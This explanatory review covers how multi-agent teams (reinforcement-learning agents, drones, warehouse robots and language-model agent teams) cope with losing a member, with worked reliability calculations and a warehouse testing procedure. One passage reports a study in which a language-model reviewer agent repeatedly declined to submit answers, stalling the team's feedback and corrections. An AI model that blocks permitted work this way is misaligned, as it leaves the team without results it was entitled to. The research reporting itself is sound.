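The choice of failures in training also matters. In the pursuit game, a team trained against the Switcher did much better than one trained with malfunctions at random moments. Mguni and colleagues didn't test whether training with varied team sizes would have worked as well. The malfunctions they studied can also be brief, so the team may get the agent back.

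The agents had no safety constraint, but Mguni and colleagues counted collisions in the road network. Teams trained against the Switcher had a collision in significantly fewer episodes.

### When varied team sizes are enough

Training with failures made no consistent difference in a study of drones that collect data from ground sensors. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained teams of one to eight drones to visit up to 36 sensors within 500 seconds. They chose each team size with probability inversely proportional to the size, so 37% of episodes began with a single drone and 5% with eight. This raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points compared with choosing all sizes equally often.

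Some policies also trained with permanent losses. At every step, each drone had a 0.05% or 0.2% chance of failing, but the last one always survived. Lamenza and colleagues tested each policy with no losses and at both failure rates:

| Chance of failure in training | Success with no losses | Success at 0.05% | Success at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% |
| 0.05% | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% |
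| 0.2% | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% |

This is a weak test of what happens when a team loses a drone. The policy trained without failures took 31.2 seconds on average whether or not drones could fail. Losing drones should slow a mission down, so probably few were lost before the work was done.

A second, harsher test compared two policies trained without failures, one with varied team sizes and the other only with teams of five. Each started with five drones, at failure chances ranging from zero to 100% per step. At 100%, only one drone is left after the first step. As the chance of failure rose, the success rate of the policy trained only on teams of five fell sharply, while the other's stayed high. An earlier study by the same researchers similarly found that policies trained with one team size worked in larger teams but poorly in smaller ones.

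In this task, training with varied team sizes made the team robust to losing a drone. The evidence comes from only one training run per condition, but the result makes sense. A failed drone disappears at once from what the others observe, so a team of five that loses a drone looks just like a team of four, which the policy has already practised. The drones can also replace each other easily in this job, because each can visit any sensor and one can often finish alone.

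Zhao and colleagues' tasks lack these advantages. In the button game, the surviving agent can't see that its partner has stopped. In StarCraft, the crashed unit stays on the battlefield and behaves strangely, and training in smaller, healthy teams wouldn't prepare the others for that. Training with varied team sizes is therefore most likely to be enough when a failed agent stops cleanly and its teammates know it has stopped. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running both kinds of training on both kinds of failure.

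### What compensation does to risk

A team can compensate for losing an agent without replacing that agent's skills. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes StarCraft teams that trained against attacks on the coordination between groups of agents. In the example games, one agent was disabled from the start. A team of eight Marines pulled its wounded units back, put a healthier one in front and concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time. Another team, which lost its only healer, protected its wounded and in some cases attacked the enemy's healer first. Both teams won, but these games were selected as examples, so they show that such compensation is possible, not how often it works.

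The healthier unit that moved to the front also took on more danger. When agents compensate for a teammate, they can shift exposure from one agent to another mid-mission, and a risk split measured beforehand wouldn't show the change. None of these studies reports how the survivors' risk changed.

The failures in these studies also come from a random number generator or an adversary regardless of what the agents do, so a drone that flies more carefully is no less likely to fail. The experiments therefore can't show whether a team that depends on one agent would learn to keep that agent out of danger.

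### Disturbed observations under safety constraints

Zhu and colleagues tested safe learning methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, by disturbing what some of the agents observed. Each agent had its own safety limit, and the team's safety cost was the sum of the agents' costs.

They prove an upper bound on how much a disturbance at one moment can add to this cost. The bound is proportional to the size of the disturbance and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is four times as high for two affected agents as for one. The bound for a whole episode has another term that grows even faster.

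Disturbing several agents at once can do more harm than the total from disturbing each one alone. For example, if one of two cars at a junction misjudges the distance, the other can still brake, but if both misjudge it, neither may brake in time.

An upper bound doesn't predict the actual damage. In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, random noise in the observations of one, two and three agents raised MACPO's average safety cost from 66 to 96, 107 and 129. These increases of 30, 41 and 63 grow much more slowly than the square of the number of agents affected. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under the same noise. But deliberately chosen disturbances raised the cost of both methods while task reward stayed about the same, so an operator who watched only task performance could miss the damage.

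Unaffected agents can partly offset such a disturbance. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is right at its safety limit and the increase in safety cost is small, some response by the unaffected agents would cancel it to a first approximation. The proof doesn't show that trained agents will find this response. It also requires that the unaffected agents' actions influence the team's safety. If the affected agent makes nearly all the causal contribution to safety, the others can do little to offset the disturbance.

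### One lost link can be enough

A team can also lose access to an agent that is still working. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) proved in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* that losing a single link between two agents can make a team's results arbitrarily bad.

In their model, agents take turns choosing the action with the highest payoff for themselves, given what the others are doing. If agent 1 can no longer see agent 2's action, it has to estimate its own payoff from the possible values, for instance by taking the highest, the lowest or the average. In their first example, three agents normally settle on an outcome worth $3-\delta$ in total, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. Once agent 1 loses sight of agent 2's action, it prefers a different action whichever of these estimates it uses. The others adjust, and the team settles on an outcome worth $5\delta$.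 If $\delta$ is 0.01, the total falls from 2.99 to 0.05.

Brown and colleagues show that the damage can be just as bad when agent 2 has much less influence than in that example and can change agent 1's payoff by at most a tiny amount $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon$ above zero, they construct a game in which the best result after the break is at most $\epsilon$ times the worst result before it. When agents sometimes explore worse actions, this can happen even if they all share the same reward.

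Two further results limit the harm. The first applies to agents that explore in this way and whose guess always lies between the lowest and highest possible payoff. If the team has fewer than $k$ possible combinations of actions, it keeps at least a fraction

$$1-8\epsilon(k-1)$$

of its best result. With $\epsilon=0.001$, three agents with two actions each have eight combinations and keep at least 93.6%. Ten such agents have 1,024 combinations, and the guarantee disappears.

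The second result is that, in a team with a shared reward, hiding agent 2 from everyone can be better than hiding it from agent 1 alone. If all the others assume that agent 2 is doing whatever helps most, the team keeps at least $1-\epsilon$ of its best result. A partial failure can be worse than a complete one because agents with different information can mislead each other. Brown and colleagues say that this needs more study before anyone treats it as design advice.

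These theorems describe the worst case in games built to produce it, without neural networks. A typical loss of communication may do much less harm. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) cut off all messages between four simulated agents for part of each episode. In the example runs, the agents still reached their goals without colliding when they had no messages for 75% of the time. At 95%, only one finished. Over 50 random episodes at each level of message loss, the success rate fell gradually as the loss increased, although the agents had never trained with lost messages. The agents used messages to refine their plans, so they could probably still act sensibly without messages.

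### Which language-model agents can a team do without?

Teams of language models usually divide their work through written instructions. The studies of such teams described here all measured how well the team did its task or how its members responded to a failure, and none included a safety constraint.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that answers questions from public data. One agent clarifies the question, a second finds a dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes the report. A coordinating agent runs the process and tries to compensate when one of the four is missing. The researchers removed each of the four in turn, using five language models and 50 questions, and had another model compare the resulting reports with those of the full team.

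The team often produced nothing useful when it lost the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it. It still gave an answer when it lost the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report, but with less detail or weaker logic. Reliability theory would suggest this result, since no report can be right without data and analysis.

The division is less clean than it sounds. Montazeri and colleagues count 243 to 280 complete failures, but there were only 250 runs for each missing agent (five models on 50 questions), so the figures probably count the judge's comments rather than failed runs. The full team won 86% to 92% of comparisons against the team without an analyst, depending on question difficulty, but it also won 81% to 87% against the team that couldn't clarify questions.

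The effect of losing an agent also depends on the model. With GPT-4o Mini, the full team won only 42% of the factual consistency comparisons against the team without the analyst, so the orchestrator must often have done the analyst's job well enough. With GPT OSS 120B, the best performer of the five models, the full team won nearly every comparison no matter which agent the other team lacked, so a stronger model didn't make the specialists easier to replace.

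In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with and without assigned roles. Three copies of one model worked on competition mathematics as a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Answers approved by the reviewer went to an evaluator that knew the solution and gave a hint if the answer was wrong. Without role instructions, all three agents usually solved the whole problem individually, and the team's first answer was right at least as often as with them.

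The roles mattered after a wrong answer, because the reviewer often refused to submit another one. With Gemma 4, 84 of the 316 runs that began with a wrong answer never submitted anything, so they never received a hint. Yang and colleagues then kept the same instructions but submitted an answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team later corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The reviewer had held the team back by following its instructions, because it controlled the team's only way to get feedback. If feedback were expensive or unreliable, a strict reviewer would help by keeping the team from wasting it.

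### Do the other models notice?

Language models don't automatically take over from a missing teammate. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) placed a model that always returned errors in groups with working ones. In the baseline condition, the others responded to its absence in only 6 of 21 runs. In eight of their 13 responses they only remarked that it was missing, in three they explicitly redistributed its work, and in two they took over a task.

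The responses depended on what the models knew about each other. The models gave 2.4 responses per run when they saw the missing model's real name, compared with 0.6 when they saw a neutral label. When their instructions didn't mention teammates, they never responded. As with the drones and the buttons, the remaining agents can respond to a loss only if they know about it, and even then they may just comment on it. Robot teams can avoid this uncertainty if a planner chooses each robot's successor in advance.

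### How team structure changes the effect of a fault

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of connecting the same kinds of language-model agents. The sequential and hierarchical teams had one route for passing on evidence, while the flat team also had a direct one. When messages went wrong, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. When messages never arrived, switching from a sequential to a flat structure turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures.

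The second route helps only if the fault doesn't affect it. If the information is wrong before the routes split, a common-cause failure occurs because both routes carry the same error.

Among runs with complete detection data, about 17% failed silently under each of the three structures, meaning that nothing flagged the failure. Silent failures made up 52% of the flat team's failures, against about 18% for the other two, because the flat team failed less often overall (32.1% of runs, against about 95%). The extra route prevented failures that the team would have detected anyway, but few of the silent ones.

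A different kind of fault can reverse the ranking. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an experiment in which one agent made mistakes or acted maliciously. The hierarchical team lost the least performance, 5.5%, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. "Hierarchical" may also mean different things in the two experiments, but the type of fault could explain much of the contrast. An agent at the top that sees several answers is well placed to check for wrong messages, whereas a team needs another route to get around a lost one.

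In the same experiment, added agents that challenged their teammates' answers or inspected their messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. But an inspector that every message must pass through becomes a single point of failure, and it can hold up good answers as well as bad ones, as the reviewer did in Yang and colleagues' team.

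## What do studies of multi-robot task allocation show?

Multi-robot task allocation is the problem of deciding which robots do which jobs. When robots can fail, most studies favour plans in which losing any one robot does little harm to the team's work. These plans assign spare robots to the most valuable tasks, even if a minor task then goes undone. The spare robots use up part of the risk budget, and in one warehouse simulation, naming each task's backup in advance made the work take 20% to 38% longer. Few of the studies let a robot's chance of failing depend on its job, so they are better evidence about criticality than about which robot should face the danger.

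### The work a failed robot leaves behind

If robots never failed, a team could send just one to each of the most valuable tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) sorts the methods for less reliable robots into two groups. Robust methods plan for uncertainty from the start, often by sending more robots than a task needs. Resilient methods reassign tasks after something goes wrong.

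*Planning to Fail* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2009) describes a side effect of reassignment. When one robot fails, the others take over its tasks, and the extra work makes them more likely to fail too. Suppose two robots each have ten rooms to search, with a 2% chance of breaking down in each room. Each robot has an 18% chance of failing to finish. If one breaks down at the start, the other has twenty rooms to search, and its chance of failing rises to 33%. The increase is smaller in a larger team because more robots share the extra work. In a team of four that divides the lost robot's rooms equally, each remaining robot's chance of failing rises only to 24%.

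Stancliff and colleagues tested whether a planner should account for robot failures from the start. They compared two plans for a team exploring an area. One came from a simple planner that searches every possible plan but ignores reliability. The other was the best plan once failures, and the backup plans that follow them, are counted. The simple planner chose a worse plan most of the time, and the best plan usually did substantially better. In a follow-up also titled *Planning to Fail*, Stancliff and Dolan (2010) likewise found that missions went better when the first allocation used the robots' failure rates.

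An example with invented numbers shows how the initial plan can matter. A fragile robot breaks down on 30% of missions and a sturdy one on 5%. Each is assigned to one of two sites, and if one breaks down, the other has to cover its site. This takes 10 minutes for the nearby site and 60 for the remote one. With the fragile robot at the remote site, takeovers add about 17 minutes per mission on average. With the robots swapped, they add about 5. The swap saves time overall if it adds less than 12.5 minutes of travel, but a planner that considers failures only after they happen would not make it.

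An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Mission Reliability Estimation for Multirobot Team Design* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2006), reports that on short missions a team of four robots can be more reliable than a team of two, even if each of the four is ten times less reliable. In the simplest case, any one surviving robot can finish the job. If the two more reliable robots each fail on 0.1% of missions, both fail on one mission in a million. If the four less reliable robots each fail on 1% of missions, all four fail on one in a hundred million. On longer missions each robot is more likely to break down, and in this example the team of two becomes safer once each of its robots fails more than 1% of the time.

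The result would also reverse if only 1% of each robot's failures came from a cause it shared with its teammates. The pair would then fail about once in 90,000 missions and the four about once in 10,000. Cheap robots from one production line could easily have that proportion of failures in common.

### Three robots and two tasks

Schwartz and Tokekar (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments*, set out the problem of spare robots in a form simple enough to solve by hand. Each robot does at most one task, and a task succeeds if at least one of its robots does. Every robot fails independently with the same probability $p$. If task $i$ is worth $t_i$ and has $x_i$ robots, the team's expected value is

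$$\sum_i t_i\,\big(1-p^{x_i}\big)$$

Placing the robots one at a time, each where it adds the most, gives the best plan. A robot that joins $x_i$ others on task $i$ adds $t_i\,p^{x_i}(1-p)$, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail and it succeeds.

Take three robots that each fail 30% of the time, and two tasks worth 70 and 30:

1. The first robot adds 49 on the valuable task and 21 on the other, so it goes to the valuable task.
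2. The second adds 14.7 as a backup there, or 21 on the cheaper task, so it goes to the cheaper one.
3. The third adds 14.7 as a backup on the valuable task and 6.3 as a backup on the other, so it joins the valuable task.

If there is a third task worth 10 points, a robot assigned to it would add only 7 to the expected value, so the third robot should still double up on the valuable task. That leaves the small task undone but gives an expected value of 84.7, compared with 77 for covering all three tasks. Doubling up is better as long as the small task is worth less than 21 points, which is the valuable task's 70 points times the 30% chance that the first robot fails.

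If each robot fails more than 65% of the time, the best plan is to send all three to the task worth 70 and none to the task worth 30.

Schwartz and Tokekar also consider a planner designed for the worst case, in which up to $\alpha$ robots fail and they are the ones whose loss does the most damage, as if an attacker had chosen them. The table uses the two tasks worth 70 and 30 again.

| Robots on the two tasks | Expected value at 30% failures | Guaranteed value if one robot can fail | Guaranteed value if two can fail |
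|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 68.1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 and 1 | 84.7 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 and 2 | 76.3 | 30 | 30 |

With three robots and two tasks, a planner that maximizes average performance covers both tasks, while one that must tolerate any two robot failures assigns all three robots to the more valuable task and gives up the other. The right amount of redundancy for the same team and tasks therefore depends on the failure model.

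In a larger example from Schwartz and Tokekar, nine robots face five tasks worth 90, 65, 55, 30 and 15 points, and up to three robots can fail. The best plan assigns 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 robots to the tasks, in that order. The most damaging failures disable both robots on the second task and the only one on the fourth, which leaves 160 of the 255 points.

Finding the best worst-case plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. Schwartz and Tokekar therefore tried a shortcut that divides the robots as evenly as possible among the most valuable tasks, testing every possible number of tasks to include. On 30,000 random problems with up to 30 robots, the shortcut averaged over 95% of the best possible value and never fell below 70%. An even division is therefore usually close to the best if the planner drops the right tasks.

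### What doubling up does to risk

Every robot has the same chance of failing, so the choice between these plans can't change how exposure is split, but it does change criticality. In the plan with two robots on the more valuable task, losing either of them lowers the team's score by 21 points on average, and losing the robot on the less valuable task lowers it by 30. If the backup is on the less valuable task instead, losing the only robot on the more valuable task lowers the score by 70, and losing either of the others lowers it by 9. The effective number of agents the team depends on is 2.9 in the better plan and 1.5 in the worse one.

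Schwartz and Tokekar show that if the team could divide robots into fractions, the best plan would make $t_i\,p^{x_i}$ equal for every task that gets robots. The loss from removing one robot from task $i$ is $t_i\,p^{x_i-1}$, which is the same quantity divided by $p$. The best plan therefore makes every robot equally critical, apart from rounding to whole robots.

Sending two robots to the same task can conflict with a shared safety constraint, however, if failure destroys the robot. Suppose two of the four survey drones fly to the cliff, each with a 4% risk of being lost. The chance that at least one returns with pictures rises from 96% to 99.84%, but the expected number of drones lost rises from 0.04 to 0.08, twice the budget. Schwartz and Tokekar's model counts the value of finished tasks but not the loss of robots. They also leave tasks with different failure probabilities to future work,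 so the model can't be used to decide whether a dangerous task should get a backup.

### Teams whose abilities have to add up

Some tasks, such as lifting a certain weight or carrying a certain amount of water, need several robots at once and fail completely if the group falls short. In *Risk-Tolerant Task Allocation and Scheduling in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Team*, Park, Messing and colleagues (2023) let the operator limit the probability of falling short. Their planner checks this limit with a sequential probability ratio test, which takes samples one by one until the evidence is clear enough. The planner uses spare robots to stay within the limit while keeping the mission as short as possible. Like Ponda, Johnson and How's limit on a team's total score, this limit applies to how well the team does its work, not to the loss of robots.

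A limit on the chance of failure can require spare robots. Suppose a fire needs 14 units of water and each robot carries 2 units on average, with a variance of 0.5. Seven robots carry 14 units on average, so they fall short half the time. If the robots' loads vary independently, eight robots fall short 16% of the time and nine fall short 3% of the time. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of failure therefore needs nine robots, two of them spares.

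When the available robots will probably fall short of what a task requires, a less predictable group can be the better choice. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar, 2021) takes this idea from animals, which prefer a steady food supply if it will keep them alive and gamble on an erratic one if it won't. Suppose two groups of robots can each lift 10 units on average, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 3. If the load weighs 8 units, the steady group succeeds 98% of the time and the erratic group 75%. If it weighs 12, their chances are 2% and 25%.

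Rudolph and colleagues built a planner that maximises the success probability of the task least likely to succeed. On 100 random problems, it generally did better than planners that used only averages or always avoided variance. They then simulated an emergency with two tasks. Clearing debris needed 11 units of strength, and putting out a fire needed 14 units of water. Six robots averaged 2 units of strength and 1 of water each, and nine averaged 1 unit of strength and 2 of water. The chances in the table follow from the scenario's averages and variances, assuming the robots vary independently.

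| Planner | Expected strength (11 needed) | Expected water (14 needed) | Chance of completing both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-adaptive | 13 | 16 | 71% |
| Risk-averse | 11 | 14 | 25% |
| Risk-neutral | 13 | 13 | 25% |

In 10,000 simulated emergencies, the risk-adaptive plan also completed both tasks much more often than the others. It did so because it had a margin of 2 units on each task, not because it sought variance. The other planners had no reason to build in a margin, since they gained nothing from exceeding a requirement. The scenario is therefore good evidence for leaving a margin but provides little evidence about when to seek variance.

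The planner's own formula also gives a lower chance of success than the table, because it treats robots of the same type as if they were all better or all worse than average at once. This works like a common cause of failure. Under that assumption, the risk-adaptive plan would complete both tasks only 43% of the time.

### How many robots should practise a task?

A spare robot is more useful if it has done the job before. *Building Redundancy in Multi-Agent Systems Using Probabilistic Action* (Wu, Wiegand and Pradhan, 2016) studies a simple way to spread practice in teams without a central controller. Each robot has a threshold and considers acting when the need for a task rises above it. Robots with low thresholds respond first, so the same few would normally do the task every time. In the method studied, each robot acts only with probability $s$ when its turn comes, so the job sometimes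 passes to robots with higher thresholds.

In one example, a task needs three of eight robots. At $s=1$, only the first three ever gain experience. At $s=0.5$, seven robots have done the task after three rounds, so the team has four experienced backups.

If $s$ is too low, not enough robots respond. For a task that needs $x$ of $n$ robots, Wu and colleagues prove that in large teams a full group almost certainly forms if $s$ is above $x/n$. To give experience to $c$ times as many robots as the task needs, $s$ should also be below about $1/c$, because above that the robots at the front of the line nearly always fill the group. With 100 robots, a task that needs 20 and a target of 40 experienced robots, $s$ should therefore be between 0.2 and about 0.5. At $s=0.3$, a full group forms about 99% of the time, and the 40th robot in line takes part in about 30% of the rounds.

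The same setting would also spread danger. Suppose the four survey drones decide in a fixed order whether to take the cliff, each with $s=0.5$. The first goes on half of the flights, the second on a quarter, the third on an eighth and the fourth on a sixteenth. Over many flights the effective number of bearers is 2.6, compared with 1 if the first drone always goes, though whichever drone goes still takes the whole risk of that flight. On one flight in sixteen, no drone goes. Lowering $s$ further would even out the turns but leave the cliff unphotographed more often.

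### Naming a successor before the failure

Multi-robot systems have no settled rule for which robot should take over when another fails. In a master's thesis from Auckland, *Design-for-Failure in Multi-Robot Systems through Integrated Architectures and Proactive Successor Allocation*, Hu (2026) tested a method that chooses a successor for every task in advance. The robots bid for each task according to the resources they would need to do it. The lowest bidder gets the task, and the second-lowest becomes its successor. If the first robot fails, the successor takes over at once. If the successor has also failed or has no capacity left, the working robots hold a new auction.

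Hu compared this with a method that names no successors and holds an auction after each failure. Four simulated robots moved goods around a small warehouse, and a robot could stop permanently at a random moment. The figures are averages over 30 runs, with times in seconds.

| Tasks | Completion time with successors | Completion time with auctions | Recovery messages with successors | Recovery messages with auctions | Average delay per auction |
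|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 51.4 | 42.9 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 5.7 | 16.4 | 0.07 |

Both methods finished every task. Named successors cut recovery messages by up to 65% and removed the delay, which was only 0.07 seconds at most, but the work took 20% to 38% longer. Hu attributes the extra time to successors that are no longer the best choice when a failure occurs.

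In this simulation, the auction was the better method when the main goal was to get the work done. With 40 tasks, a failure left an average of 5.5 tasks without a robot, and using named successors added 16.4 seconds compared with the auction. Each auction would have to delay the whole team by about 3 seconds for the two methods to take the same time. A slow or crowded radio network could cause that delay, and a robot that has to act almost immediately can't wait for an auction at all.

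Hu also tried a more elaborate rule for choosing successors, which penalises robots with long routes. It barely changed the number of messages and shortened the work by at most 5%. Inheriting work doesn't make a simulated robot more likely to fail, so the simulation leaves out the feedback that Stancliff and colleagues describe. A rule that keeps inherited work away from busy robots might matter more if that feedback were included.

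Some failures don't require another robot to take over the task. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), simulated rescue robots failed at half of their individual actions but could try again. One allocation algorithm achieved 9,763 rescues by itself and 28,364 when the robots also followed a behavior tree, a set of rules by which a robot retries a failed action or switches to another. Retrying made far more difference than the choice of allocation algorithm, though it would not help a robot that has crashed.

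### Specialists or interchangeable robots?

Two simulation studies from 2026 compare robots that can do a whole job with robots that each do one part. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) used a job modelled on leafcutter ants, in which robots bring objects from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. A generalist carries each object the whole way. Specialists work in pairs. A "dropper" lets objects slide down the slope, and a "collector" carries them the rest of the way to the nest.

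The researchers trained neural networks for each role by simulated evolution, with three runs per role, and then tested pairs of robots. The generalist pairs delivered more objects than the specialist pairs. A specialist pair can do no better than its weaker member, since a fast dropper achieves nothing if the collector misses the objects. The specialists also have to find and pick up each object twice.

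The comparison somewhat favours the generalists. Each role had the same number of training trials, but a generalist's trial lasted four minutes and a specialist's lasted one minute, so a generalist trained for twice as long as a dropper and a collector combined. The specialists had also trained alone, and they met situations in the shared arena that were new to them.

*The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) repeats the comparison with different training budgets and team sizes. Generalists matched or beat specialists up to these budgets:

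| Robots in the team | Largest evaluation budget at which generalists kept up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 |
| 8 | 30 |

With enough training, specialists therefore outperform generalists, and they need less training in larger teams. Some generalists in teams of eight also began to divide the work. Robots that started near the source only dropped objects and the others only collected them, although all eight ran the same network. Their roles depended on where they started, much like those of the drone that always gets the cliff because it launches closest to it.

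Leopardi and colleagues didn't simulate any breakdowns, but their effects can be inferred from the structure of the job. A generalist that loses its partner can keep delivering objects. A collector that loses its dropper can only clear the objects that have already slid down, and a dropper without a collector delivers nothing. If all the droppers among the eight identical robots failed, the others could in principle switch roles, but only if something moved them to the other end of the arena.

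### Which split each study favours

In this table, "spread" and "concentrated" refer to work or criticality, because none of these studies compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of danger among the robots.

| Study | How things go wrong | Pattern it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Stancliff and colleagues (2006) | Robots break down at known rates | Spread over more robots, on short missions |
| Stancliff and colleagues (2009) | Robots break down and survivors inherit their work | Neither in general, but the first plan should use failure rates |
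| Schwartz and Tokekar, average case | Robots fail independently, all with the same probability | Spread criticality, with backups on valuable tasks |
| Schwartz and Tokekar, worst case | The most damaging failures occur, up to a fixed number | Robots spread almost evenly over a few valuable tasks |
| Park and colleagues | Abilities and requirements are uncertain | Spread, through spare robots |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Abilities are uncertain | Neither, but steady groups if the expected total is enough and erratic ones if it isn't |
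| Wu and colleagues | Experienced robots may become unavailable | Spread practice, as long as enough robots respond |
| Hu | A robot stops for good | Neither, but auctions finish sooner and named successors need fewer messages |
| *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* | Single actions fail and robots can retry | Neither |
| Leopardi and colleagues | No failures | Spread, for pairs with little training |
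| *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* | The comparison concerns training cost, not failures | Spread with little training, concentrated on specialists with more |

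## How should a designer choose and test a split?

Before choosing between a spread and a concentrated split, a designer needs to know which agents' failures would hurt the team most. This means measuring how often each agent fails and how much the team loses without it, and checking for failures that affect several agents at once. In the warehouse example below, four robots share the risk almost evenly, but one accounts for three quarters of the expected loss. Training a reserve for that robot helps more than capping its risk. Engineers have long used similar methods on weapons and nuclear plants, but these methods work best when someone can list in advance how each part might fail, which is hard for a learned policy.

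### Five steps for a warehouse team

A lifter brings heavy pallets down from high shelves, and three interchangeable carriers take the goods to the packing area. The full team ships 400 orders per shift, and its shared safety constraint allows an average of 0.02 disabled robots per shift. All numbers in the warehouse example are illustrative.

The designer first runs the trained team through 10,000 simulated shifts and logs which jobs each robot did in each shift, how long it worked and whether an accident disabled it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that a count of failures gives a rate only if someone also records how much the system operated, for example in miles, task-hours or tool calls. Here the lifter has 60 accidents and the carriers have 50, 46 and 44, for a total of 200, which uses up the whole budget. The exposures are 0.60%, 0.50%,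 0.46% and 0.44%, so the effective number of bearers is 3.9 out of 4.

The second step is to disable each robot in turn and run another 1,000 shifts. The team ships 80 orders without the lifter, a loss of 80%, and 380 with any one carrier disabled, a loss of 5%. The simulated breakdown should resemble a real one, since a broken-down carrier that blocks an aisle does more harm than one removed from the simulation. Disabling a robot at the start of a shift overstates the loss from a mid-shift accident, so a careful evaluator would vary when the breakdown happens.

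The designer next tests for failures that coincide. If the carriers failed independently, all three would break down in the same shift about once in ten million shifts. The log contains ten such shifts. In each of them, low sun through the loading door dazzled the carriers' identical cameras. These events make up 21% of the carriers' accidents, which is the fraction $\beta$ in the beta-factor model. The designer then disables all three carriers together and finds that the team ships nothing. A simulator can reveal a common cause only if its builders included it, so a log with no coinciding failures doesn't rule out causes they left out.

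The fourth step is to multiply the chance of each loss by its effect. Pan and colleagues use a similar simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation times its average severity.

| What fails | Chance per shift | Orders lost | Expected loss, as a share of a shift's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifter | 0.60% | 80% | 0.480% |
| First carrier alone | 0.40% | 5% | 0.020% |
| Second carrier alone | 0.36% | 5% | 0.018% |
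| Third carrier alone | 0.34% | 5% | 0.017% |
| All three carriers together | 0.10% | 100% | 0.100% |

The lifter has 30% of the exposure but 76% of the expected loss. The sun causes more expected loss than all the carriers' separate accidents combined, and a blind over the loading door might fix that.

Finally, the designer retrains the team with new random seeds and repeats the tests. Suppose the lifter's exposure in five retrained teams is 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%. All five teams stay within the budget of 0.02, so checking the total cost against the budget would not reveal that the lifter causes four times as much expected loss in the last team as in the first. The lifter's criticality stays near 80% in every team because no carrier can reach the high shelves.

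Retraining matters because results can vary far more between training runs than between repeated tests of one run. Zheng and colleagues tested each transport team on 500 starting situations. With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate had a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points across seeds, but chance variation in 500 tests would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. More test episodes would therefore have added little information compared with more training runs.

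Five passing runs are still weak evidence about a training method, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. A designer who plans to deploy one particular trained team can instead test that team thoroughly, but must repeat the tests after retraining it.

### How many trials does a rare failure need?

If an agent fails with probability $q$ per trial, independently each time, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $q$, the designer needs enough clean trials to bring this down to 5%:

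$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

Estimating the failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is low, because the estimate's precision depends on how many failures occur. It takes about 15 failures to estimate the rate to within roughly 50%, and about 96 to estimate it to within 20%.

| Failure rate per trial | Clean trials to show the rate is lower | Trials to estimate it within 50% | Trials to estimate it within 20% |
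|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |

All four robots work in every shift, so measuring them separately doesn't take four times as many trials. But any of the four bounds could be wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them at once, the designer should use about $4.4/q$ clean trials instead of $3/q$.

In the warehouse, the lifter had 60 accidents in 10,000 shifts, which puts its exposure between about 0.46% and 0.77%. The carriers' figures of 0.50% and 0.44% could easily differ by chance, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 200,000 shifts. Since the carriers are interchangeable, the designer can pool their accidents instead.

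A test with too few trials can also miss a common cause. An event that happens in 0.1% of shifts has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 of them. Running 3,000 shifts on a real warehouse floor takes almost three years at three shifts a day.

Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates trials on the conditions where failures are likely or severe. Suppose low sun occurs in 2% of shifts and disables all three carriers in 5% of those. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the designer needs 59 low-sun shifts, compared with about 3,000 shifts chosen at random. Multiplying the measured 5% by the 2% gives the failure rate across all shifts, 0.1%. The method reduces the number of trials only if someone already suspects that low sun causes failures.

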